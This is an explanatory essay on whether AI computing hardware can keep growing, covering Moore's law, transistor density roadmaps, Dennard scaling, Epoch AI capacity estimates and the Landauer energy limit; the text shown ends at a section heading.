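# Whether the Computing Hardware Behind AI Can Grow Without an Upper Limit

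## What it means to say that computing hardware can grow without limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computing hardware, mostly specialized chips that companies install by the hundred thousand in data centers. The capacity of that hardware has multiplied several times over in the past few years, and many people who write about the future of AI assume it will keep multiplying. Some defend this assumption, but more often they just extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart into the future.

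Whether computing hardware can keep growing is several questions, because growth depends on the size of transistors, the energy each calculation takes, the speed at which data moves, and the supply of factories, electricity and money. Any of these can reach a limit before the others do.

### Transistors, chips and compute

A transistor is an electrical switch in which a voltage on one terminal controls whether current can pass between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors into a logic gate, which combines zeros and ones by a fixed rule, and wire gates into circuits that add and multiply. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds the transistors and their wiring. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes how manufacturers deposit layers of material on silicon and pattern them with lasers, forming billions of transistors and wires on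 a few square centimeters. They make all the components of a circuit at the same time, which is a large part of why one more transistor costs so little.

Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate of about 2×10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up eight bits (the FP8 format). The peak rate depends on the format because a chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, though with less precision. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware, estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One H100 running at its peak rate would need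 about 8,000 years to do that much calculation. A hundred thousand of them would need about a month, and longer in practice because real workloads fall short of the peak.

AI developers want more compute because, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* overview, systems trained with more compute, power and data have consistently performed better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, and that this growth enabled chatbots, image generation and protein structure prediction. The machines behind this growth now hold more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Developers also need compute to run trained models, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than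 supply.

### Where the assumption comes from

Moore's widely cited 1965 paper, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was about cost, and its claim was much narrower than the one it is now used to support. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the share of defective chips, so at any time there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one. That number was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling about every year. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that it would reach roughly 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's timeline entry for 1965, he drew his trend line through five data points.

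Moore expected the rate to stay "nearly constant for at least ten years" and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". In 1975, according to the Computer History Museum, he slowed the rate to a doubling about every two years, which is the version people now call Moore's law. The original was therefore a ten-year forecast about the cheapest size of chip, not a prediction of endless growth.

In the same year, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also surpass humans at designing machines, and "could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument concerns design ability and does not depend on any particular trend in silicon. On hardware, he expected computers to gain an advantage in "pulse repetition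 speed", according to a line in organism.earth's collection of his quotations. Combined with Moore's curve, Good's argument suggests that the doubling time itself might shorten if machines design the chips.

Two later writers turned this into forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much processing the brain does, extended past hardware trends, and concluded that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil claimed that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. He treated integrated circuits as the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In his account, each technology's growth flattens out and the next takes over. His forecast covered a century,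 whereas Moore's, thirty-six years earlier, had covered ten years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil accepted that physics sets a ceiling but argued that it is enormously high.

### Three different claims

Someone who says that computing hardware will keep growing may mean any of these:

- Hardware growth has no limit at all.
- It has limits, but they are too distant to matter to the forecast in question.
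- Today's growth rate will last through the period of the forecast.

When pressed, hardly anyone defends the claim that computing hardware can grow without limit. The claim seems hard to defend, partly because atoms have a size. Markov notes that atomic spacing caps density at about one device per nanometer, even for radical designs.

The claim about distant limits is more reasonable, but nobody can judge it without a date. A limit fifteen years away is irrelevant to a forecast for 2030 but may determine one for 2050.

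A steady rate is by far the most demanding of the three, and it is what most forecasts use. People tend to argue for it by showing that physical limits are remote, but growth can slow well before it reaches those limits. According to Markov, the industry's consensus estimates once predicted 10 GHz processors for the chip generation labeled 45 nanometers, but the actual processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. No law of physics ruled out 10 GHz, but the chips would have run too hot because Dennard scaling, the rule by which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, had stopped working.

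### Exponential, faster and S-shaped growth

The claims go with different curves. Write C for computing capacity and r for a growth rate.

Under exponential growth, capacity grows at a rate proportional to its current level, dC/dt = rC, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. Capacity eventually passes every finite level, but it is still finite on any given date.

Good's loop suggests faster-than-exponential growth, since more capacity also speeds up the growth rate. A simple version is dC/dt = rC^(1+a), with a greater than zero, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The times add up to 24 months, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into two years and capacity becomes infinite on a definite date. Researchers who model AI improving its own hardware usually concede that a plateau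 must come first. But their simplified equation has no term for the plateau, so forecasters have to get its height and date, which they need to know, from somewhere else.

S-shaped growth levels off at a ceiling. The standard equation is dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K), where C is capacity and K is the ceiling. When C is far below K, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1 and the curve looks exponential, so the ceiling is hard to detect in advance. Suppose capacity starts out growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the present rate for AI chips. When it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, a slowdown too small to distinguish from noise in any real dataset. About 2.4 years later, capacity is at half the ceiling and the factor has dropped to 1.6. Real hardware may not follow this equation, but the example shows why fast recent growth is weak evidence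 about how much room is left.

### Two ways to split the growth

Two identities make the question more tractable. They hold by definition, for one chip or for all the chips in the world:

compute rate (FLOP/s) = power (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule)

compute rate (FLOP/s) = money spent on hardware (dollars) × performance per dollar (FLOP/s per dollar)

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 700 watts and about $25,000. At FP8, it therefore performs about 2.8×10^12 FLOP per joule and provides about 80 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

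The same calculation works for the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s worldwide and found that the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts. That comes to roughly 3×10^22 FLOP/s, at about 3×10^12 FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because of servers, networking and the facility itself, so efficiency measured at the electricity meter is about half as high.

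Growth factors multiply in the same way. If capacity is to grow 2.5 times in a year and efficiency stays the same, power has to grow 2.5 times. Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got per inflation-adjusted dollar rose about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If that continues, 2.5-fold annual growth in capacity requires spending to grow about 1.7 times every year (2.5 divided by 1.49). The 49% is a poor guide to any single year, because performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

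Anyone who predicts that computing hardware will keep growing has to say which factor will grow. "Compute will rise a thousandfold" could mean a thousand times the electricity, a thousand times the efficiency, or some mixture, and increasing electricity use faces different obstacles from increasing efficiency.

### Loose and tight limits

Only some limits are useful for forecasting. Markov's review examines how closely real machines can approach each of the known limits to computation. A limit is loose if it lies far above anything that can be built, and tight if real machines come near it.

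The most fundamental physical limits are the loosest. The physicists Seth Lloyd and Lawrence Krauss derived limits from basic constants of nature that, as Markov reports them, would let Moore's law continue for another 150 and 600 years. He considers them "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, is also loose, since present chips dissipate vastly more. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap projected only another 10 to 20 years of Moore's law, for both technological and economic reasons. Counting from 2014, when Markov was writing, that puts its end between 2024 and 2034.

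Markov singles out a limit based on distance as reasonably tight. It comes from a 1988 proof by Fisher, which relies on the facts that signals travel at a finite speed and processing units take up space. In t time steps, a unit on a flat chip can exchange signals only with units inside an area proportional to t². Each of those units can perform at most about t operations in that time, so the total work that can feed into one answer is at most proportional to t³. A calculation of T operations therefore needs at least about the cube root of T steps, no matter how many processors it uses. Stacking circuits in three dimensions lowers this minimum to the fourth root. For a trillion operations, ignoring constant factors, the minimum is 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block.

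Fisher's bound limits how fast a single calculation can finish, but not total capacity, because ten separate machines can still do ten separate jobs.

Limits also rest on assumptions, and a limit is of little use without them because engineers are good at finding the weak one. Optics textbooks say that a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength. For the 193-nanometer lasers that chipmakers used, this put the smallest feature near 69 nanometers. Chipmakers used the same lasers to reach the generations labeled 45 to 22 nanometers, and later 14, by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. Markov comments, "Clearly, some limits are formulated to be broken!" Trends also need their assumptions stated, since growth laws, according to Markov, "only capture ongoing scaling and will break down in the future".

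### How fast capacity is growing now

The best current global figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as the first ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, show up in the sales figures.

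To get such a number, Epoch AI uses company earnings statements, analysts and press reports to estimate how many chips of each type the large designers have sold. It then converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia's sales and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. An error of the same percentage every year would not change the growth rate, so the 2.5 is more reliable than any single total.

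Estimates of computing capacity count the chips delivered and their rated performance. Some of those chips are not yet installed in a data center, and actual speed differs from rated speed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on links between chips, had grown 4.6 times.

The 2.5 also describes growth in new sales, not in the installed total, which would keep growing quickly for a while after sales leveled off. When sales grow 2.5 times a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of everything ever sold. If sales then held level, the total would still rise by 60% the next year and by about 38% the year after.

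The computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster than the world total. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s to about 760,000. That trend rests on ten data points, and when Epoch randomly varied the data within its likely errors, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027, and expected the largest site to return to the trend around the end of that year.

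Growth rates are easier to think about as the time it takes to grow tenfold, or by one order of magnitude. In years, that time is 1 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For a factor of 2.5, the logarithm is 0.398, so growing tenfold takes about 2.5 years.

| What is growing | Factor per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
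| Transistors per chip under Moore's law | 1.41 | 24 months | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4.1 | 6 months | 1.6 years | 4.9 years |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter, in 2023 | 6 | 5 months | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |

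These rates cannot all last. In March 2026 the largest data center held about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4% of the world total, which Epoch AI put at 20.2 million. If the largest data center's capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and the world total by a factor of 2.5, then in about twelve years that data center would exceed the world total that includes it.

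## How small transistors can get

For about forty years, engineers got more computing out of a chip mainly by shrinking its transistors. Smaller transistors took up less room, switched faster and used less power. Transistors are still getting smaller, but slowly, and shrinking them no longer brings most of the speed and power benefits it once did.

### When smaller also meant faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when an engineer divides every length in a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by the same factor k. The transistor's gate is a conducting plate, and a thin insulator separates it from the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. The gate works as a capacitor whose capacitance C is proportional to the plate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of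 k, so C falls by a factor of k. Each switch takes energy proportional to CV², where V is the voltage, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of k³. Electrons have a shorter channel to cross, so the transistor can switch k times as often, and at that rate its power falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per unit area stays the same.

Chipmakers usually shrank transistor dimensions by a factor of about 1.4 per generation. That gave them twice as many transistors in the same area, running 40% faster, with no more heat to remove.

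The rule failed around 2005 because the supply voltage, V, stopped falling. A transistor never switches off completely, so some current always leaks through. Below a threshold voltage this current falls exponentially, but at room temperature each tenfold drop takes a reduction of at least 60 millivolts. The electrons' heat energy sets this minimum, so shrinking the transistor does not lower it. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can therefore increase leakage up to tenfold. By the early 2000s leakage was a large part of a chip's power use, so manufacturers stopped lowering the threshold. Fast switching needs a supply voltage well above the threshold, so the supply voltage stopped falling too, at around one volt.

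| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 1/k |
| Switches per second | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1/k |
| Power per area | 1 | k |

With the voltage fixed, each generation of chips gives off k times as much heat per unit area as the last, even if the clock runs no faster. If the clock speeds up as before, the factor is k². The industry gave up on faster clocks, which is why the 10 GHz processors it had predicted never arrived. Even at a constant clock speed, four generations at k = 1.4 would leave enough power to run only about a quarter of the transistors at once. Real chips did better because voltages still fell slightly and designers found other savings. But designers still have to keep parts of a chip, called dark silicon, switched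 off or slowed down.

Dark silicon made specialized circuits more attractive, since a circuit that does one job efficiently is worth having even if it sits idle half the time. AI chips are one result. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the computer architect John Hennessy (2026) dates the flattening of general-purpose processors to around 2012. He thinks growth from specialized chips is running down too, because they have already delivered most of the easy gains.

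### What "2 nm" refers to

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length. The newest in volume production is 2 nm, which TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the largest contract chipmaker) calls N2. Later names use angstroms, or tenths of a nanometer, so A14 means 1.4 nm. The names once matched a real dimension of the transistor, but *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* describes them as marketing that stopped matching actual dimensions years ago.

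Engineers use two other lengths, gate pitch and cell height. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, a ready-made block of a few transistors that designers use to assemble a chip. Multiplying the two gives an area that indicates how densely logic can be packed. Imec, a Belgian research center that develops processes with most of the large chipmakers, puts a 2 nm process at a gate pitch of about 48 nm and a cell height of about 132 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

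Transistor density can be calculated from these lengths. As Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains, a simple logic gate with four transistors is three gate pitches wide in a modern process, and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, has 32 transistors and is about 19 gate pitches wide. The usual formula weights the logic gate's density at 60% and the flip-flop's at 40%. For cells 138 nm high with a gate pitch of 45 nm, this gives 237 million transistors per square millimeter.

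Estimates of transistor density for the same process can differ by about a third. The analysis firm TechInsights puts TSMC's N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimeter, Intel's 18A at 238 million and Samsung's process at 231 million, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives 236 million for N2 and 184 million for 18A. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that such figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of cells. Even at 313 million per square millimeter, each "2 nm" transistor takes up, on average, the area of a square 57 nm on a side.

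### What gets in the way

A transistor is only useful if its gate can turn it off. In the older flat design, the gate lies on top of the channel, and as the channel gets shorter, the voltage at its far end starts to pull current through it regardless of what the gate does. Chipmakers first responded by standing the channel up as a thin fin with the gate on three sides (the FinFET). At 2 nm they have moved to gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each one. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that this improves the gate's control even over short channels.

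Tunneling, in which electrons pass straight through a barrier only a few atoms thick, is harder to design around. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 report by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, collects published estimates of how small the parts of a transistor can get. One, from 2000, put the thinnest practical gate insulator at 1.3 nm, with 0.7 nm for an ideal barrier and at least 0.6 nm for surface roughness. Chipmakers got past that problem by switching to an insulator that gives the same capacitance in a thicker layer. Another estimate, from 2010, put the minimum gate length in a silicon chip at around 3 nm. Laboratories have made smaller single devices, including a one-atom transistor in 2012 and a transistor with a fin 0.6 nm wide in 2020.

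The space needed around the gate currently limits how densely transistors can be packed. Each gate pitch has to hold the gate, an insulating spacer on either side and a metal contact that brings in the current, and a contact that is too narrow has too much resistance. Imec expects the pitch to reach 42 nm around 2030 and then stay there for three generations. Production gates are still more than ten nanometers long, so tunneling through the channel does not yet limit density.

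Wires have a similar problem. If a wire's width and thickness both shrink by a factor of k, its resistance per unit length rises by k². Its capacitance per unit length hardly changes, so a signal takes k² times as long to cover the same distance. Resistance rises even faster in very narrow copper wires, because electrons scatter off the sides and the lining around the copper takes up a growing share of the width. The tightest wire pitch was 40 nm at the 7 nm node, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*. *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*, benb's forum summary of an imec roadmap, gives 23 nm for the last FinFET generation, 22 nm for the first gate-all-around generation and 21 nm for the next.

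Memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking, so a chip with a lot of memory gains less from a new process than the improvement in logic density suggests. Chips keep the data they need most urgently in static memory (SRAM), which usually takes six transistors per bit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* puts Intel's 18A cell at 0.021 square micrometers, down from 0.024 two generations earlier but about the same as in TSMC's N5 process of 2020 and its later N3E. It gives a density of 32 megabits per square millimeter for 18A, against the 38 that TSMC claims for N2. PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* reports a tie at 38. The two articles may differ only in how much overhead they count. Cells of that size packed without gaps would hold 48 megabits per square millimeter, but the circuits that read and write them take up the rest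 of the area.

### Ways to keep adding transistors, and what they cost

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. A process with 20% more density makes transistors cheaper only if a finished wafer costs less than 20% more and the yield, the share of chips that work, holds up. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* puts Samsung's 2 nm yields at 50–60%, which nearly doubles the cost of each working transistor compared with perfect yield. Foundries do not publish the figures needed to settle whether cost per transistor is still falling, so what follows is partly inference.

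Gate-all-around transistors shrink the cell, so they can lower the cost per transistor. But the gains between processes that use this design are small enough that a modest rise in wafer prices would cancel the savings from any one of them. TSMC promises more than 20% extra logic density for A14, due in 2028, compared with N2. Its A13 process, due a year later, saves another 6% of area, and an improved 2 nm process called N2U adds 2–3% to logic density, according to TSMC (2026).

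Backside power delivery moves the wires that supply power to the underside of the chip, where they can be much wider, and leaves the front for signals. This reduces losses and makes room for smaller cells, but it is mainly a way to deliver power. Because the manufacturer must also thin the wafer and process both faces, any saving per transistor has to come from extra density. TSMC claims a significant density gain for A16, its first process with this feature, whereas TrendForce links Intel's use of it to the lower density of 18A. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 has slipped to 2027.

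The next big change to the transistor itself is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Digital logic uses pairs of transistors, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Today they sit side by side, but a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* puts the density gain at up to 80% as the technology matures. Cost per transistor could fall if manufacturers can pattern both levels together, because many of the extra transistors would need few extra steps. Finishing one level before building the next would mean paying for many steps twice.

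No company has announced a production date for CFETs. In mid-2026 imec expected them at the A7 node in about 2033, but in November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, predicted commercial use in 2036, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). IBM hopes to mass-produce its own stacked design within five years at the earliest. TSMC has shown a test circuit of about a thousand transistors.

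In the longer term, manufacturers may replace the silicon channel with a material a few atoms thick, which the gate can control more easily. James (2026) reports in *Post-silicon era gets closer* that imec, ASML and TSMC made such transistors on standard production equipment and that 94% of them worked. That rate is impressive for a research project but too low for a chip with a hundred billion transistors. The transistors' 50 nm pitch is also no tighter than silicon's today.

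Stacking finished chips, or dies, is already practical. Huawei's logic folding stacks parts of the circuit rather than individual transistors, and 凤凰网 reports that it raised density in a phone chip by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimeter of finished chip. But manufacturers still have to make each layer and pay extra to bond them, so stacking mostly adds transistors without making them cheaper. It can save some money by letting memory, which barely shrinks on newer processes, stay on an older, cheaper one. Stacking also makes cooling harder, because the heat from all the layers has to leave through the same area. Hennessy lists cooling, the density of connections and yield as the main challenges.

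Manufacturers can fit more transistors into one AI "chip" by placing more silicon side by side in a larger package. Package size is measured in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimeters. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 for 2028, enough for about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. That is 2.5 times the area, while density is due to rise by about 20% over the same period. The number of transistors per package can therefore keep rising quickly even if density barely improves, but the buyer pays for nearly all the extra silicon.

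### How fast density is rising now

Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 190 transistors per square millimeter, and Apple's M1 of 2020 had about 134 million. That works out to a doubling every two and a half years. (Moore's law counts transistors per chip, and chips also grew in area, which helps to explain its shorter doubling time of two years.)

Transistor density has recently grown more slowly than Moore's pace of doubling every two years. TSMC's N7 process, in volume production since 2018, has 91 million transistors per square millimeter by Angstronomics' calculation. N2 followed in late 2025 with 236 million, according to the estimate with the most comparable method. Density therefore rose 2.6-fold in seven and a half years, or doubled every 5.4 years, while Moore's pace would have produced a rise of about 13-fold. TechInsights' higher figure for N2 gives a doubling time of 4.2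 years. Intel's move from its 10 nm process in 2019 to 18A in 2025 implies a doubling time of five to seven years, depending on the estimate used.

Imec's 2026 roadmap extends to 2038. The last two columns here follow from multiplying its gate pitch by its cell height:

| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
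| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

A 3.2-fold gain in 13 years is a doubling every 7.6 years, while Moore's pace would give about a 90-fold gain over the same period. The table already includes the benefit of CFETs, which shorten the cell by stacking the two transistors, so a delay to CFETs makes the later rows less certain. In the roadmap that Wccftech describes, A3 arrives in 2040, which would stretch the doubling time to nearly nine years.

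TSMC plans even slower growth in density over the next few years. If A14 and A13 deliver what it promises, density will rise by about 28% between late 2025 and 2029, a doubling time of around eleven years. Intel plans trial production of its next process, 14A, in 2027. According to Pravda.ru's *Nvidia и Apple присматриваются*, Intel claims 14A will offer 15–20% more performance at the same power or use 25–35% less power at the same performance. These claims don't include a density figure, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them.

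Transistor density grows about 9% a year on imec's schedule. AI computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so density would supply roughly a tenth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest has to come from more silicon, better chip designs and lower-precision number formats.

### Estimates of the room left

The online writer Veedrac made one of the more optimistic estimates in 2021. Epoch AI summarizes it as a likely achievable 20- to 100-fold improvement in density, depending on how well three-dimensional stacking works. The lower figure comes from dividing the density that the industry's roadmap implied for a flat chip in 2028, about a billion transistors per square millimeter, by that of Nvidia's chips at the time, about 50 million.

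The factor of 100 is a further reduction in volume per transistor, on top of the earlier gains. Veedrac first imagined a stack of a hundred logic layers, which would use about two billion atoms per transistor. He then imagined fitting each transistor into a cube 120 atoms wide, and multiplied the volume by ten to leave room for wiring and power, which comes to about 20 million atoms. He offered no design for such a device and argued only that physics allows it. As a precedent he pointed to flash memory, which already had 144 layers. But flash manufacturers etch through many layers at once, while logic generally needs separate patterning for each layer, so flash is a poor guide to what stacked logic would cost.

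The flat part of Veedrac's estimate is behind schedule. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, or 98 million per square millimeter, and its B200 of 2024 has about 130 million, 2.6 times Veedrac's starting point. Even with TechInsights' figure of 313 million for N2, adding 20% for A14 gives only about 380 million in 2028. On imec's roadmap, the same 313 million grows to a billion in 2038, ten years later than Veedrac estimated. Veedrac may well be right about how much room for improvement remains, but that doesn't support a forecast that needs the improvement by 2030.

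Hobbhahn and Besiroglu asked a narrower question: how fast can a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI runs on, become? Their model for Epoch AI uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that two features, the number of cores (small processing units that work in parallel) and the process size, explain about 95% of the variation in performance. The fitted equation is:

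log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

The forecast extends the trends in process size and core count until each reaches a limit. Process size stops shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nm. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one, until a core cannot get any simpler. Across a thousand random draws of both limits, the median dates for reaching them were 2030 and 2033, and performance ended up between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

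The equation is reasonably accurate for later chips, though it somewhat underestimates their performance. For the H100, which has 16,896 cores and is made on a process labeled 4 nm, it gives 5×10^13 FLOP/s, while Nvidia lists 6.7×10^13. For the RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, it gives 6.5×10^13, while Nvidia lists about 1.05×10^14. The best chips are already in the range where, according to the model, progress should stop.

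The predicted ceiling is much less convincing. The model uses the node's name as a stand-in for transistor size, then applies a limit based on the size of atoms. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that process size was a "made-up term", but found that it had closely tracked the transistor's smallest real dimension, which it may not continue to do. Imec's "0.7 nm" process is due in 2033, the same year as the model's second limit, but it has a gate pitch of 42 nm, and imec expects density to rise another 1.7-fold by 2038.

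The model also leaves out stacking and tensor cores. Tensor cores are circuits that perform most of the computation in AI by multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. With them, the H100 reaches 2×10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and Hennessy lists Google's TPU v7 at 2.3×10^15 in 16-bit. The forecast is about 32-bit arithmetic, so these figures don't refute it, but they do make it a poor guide to when AI chips will stop improving.

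### False alarms and real slowing

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades. Transistor density rose by a factor of roughly 300 in the two decades after 2000, despite warnings that the law might soon fail. *MIT Technology Review* noted in 2000 that such predictions had become an industry joke, but explained why this time might be different. The industry's roadmap called for pitches of 100 nm by 2005 and listed problems with "no known solutions", and Paul Packan, a researcher at Intel, had warned in *Science* that the law was in serious danger.

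Packan and others like him were usually right about the obstacle but wrongly assumed that nobody would find a way around it. Chipmakers did so by changing the insulator, the shape of the transistor or the light they printed with. This record is a good reason to distrust predictions of the year when density will stop rising. It is weaker evidence about how fast density will rise, because growth can slow a lot without stopping.

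In 2019, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Moore's law had finished, that progress had slowed to a few percent a year, and that ten years might bring only a doubling. This was too pessimistic, because TSMC's density rose 2.6-fold in the seven and a half years after N7. But a prediction of a doubling every two years would have been too high by a factor of five. Hennessy also finds that the time between nodes is increasing, and notes that the industry gave up its shared roadmap about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard.

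Recent roadmaps have mostly been too optimistic. Around 2020 imec planned a gate pitch of 40–44 nm for the 2 nm node, according to SemiWiki, but it now gives 48 nm. An older imec roadmap put the 0.2 nm node in 2036, while the current one puts even the 0.3 nm node in 2038. Little more than a year earlier, imec had put the 0.3 nm node in 2035, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*.

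## How little energy a calculation can use

Transistor density now doubles about every five years, but the energy efficiency of AI chips has been doubling about twice as fast. Efficiency cannot keep doubling forever, because physics sets a minimum energy for the kind of calculation that today's chips do. Estimates of how close a real chip could come to that minimum differ by orders of magnitude.

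### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to release heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 either way. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible states, so the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

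At 300 K, a little above room temperature, kT is 4.1×10^-21 joules, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, kT ln 2, is 2.9×10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5×10^20 bits. Physicists first measured this amount of heat in 2012, and in 2016 a team flipped a magnetic bit using only 44% more energy than the minimum. Erasing a bit in a finite time always takes more than the minimum, and halving the time doubles the extra energy.

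Ordinary chips erase information all the time. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Once the chip overwrites the inputs, it has no record of which pair produced the 0.

Holding a bit in place also takes much more energy than erasing it. Heat jostles the electrons, and the chance that a jolt carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half. In a chip with 10^11 transistors, each switching a billion times a second, there are 10^20 chances for an error every second. A barrier of 46 kT would limit the chip to about one error a second, and a barrier of 100 kT would practically eliminate errors. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for dependable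 logic at about 100 kT per switch, or 4×10^-19 joules, though neural networks can tolerate some errors and might run below it.

### From one switch to one calculation

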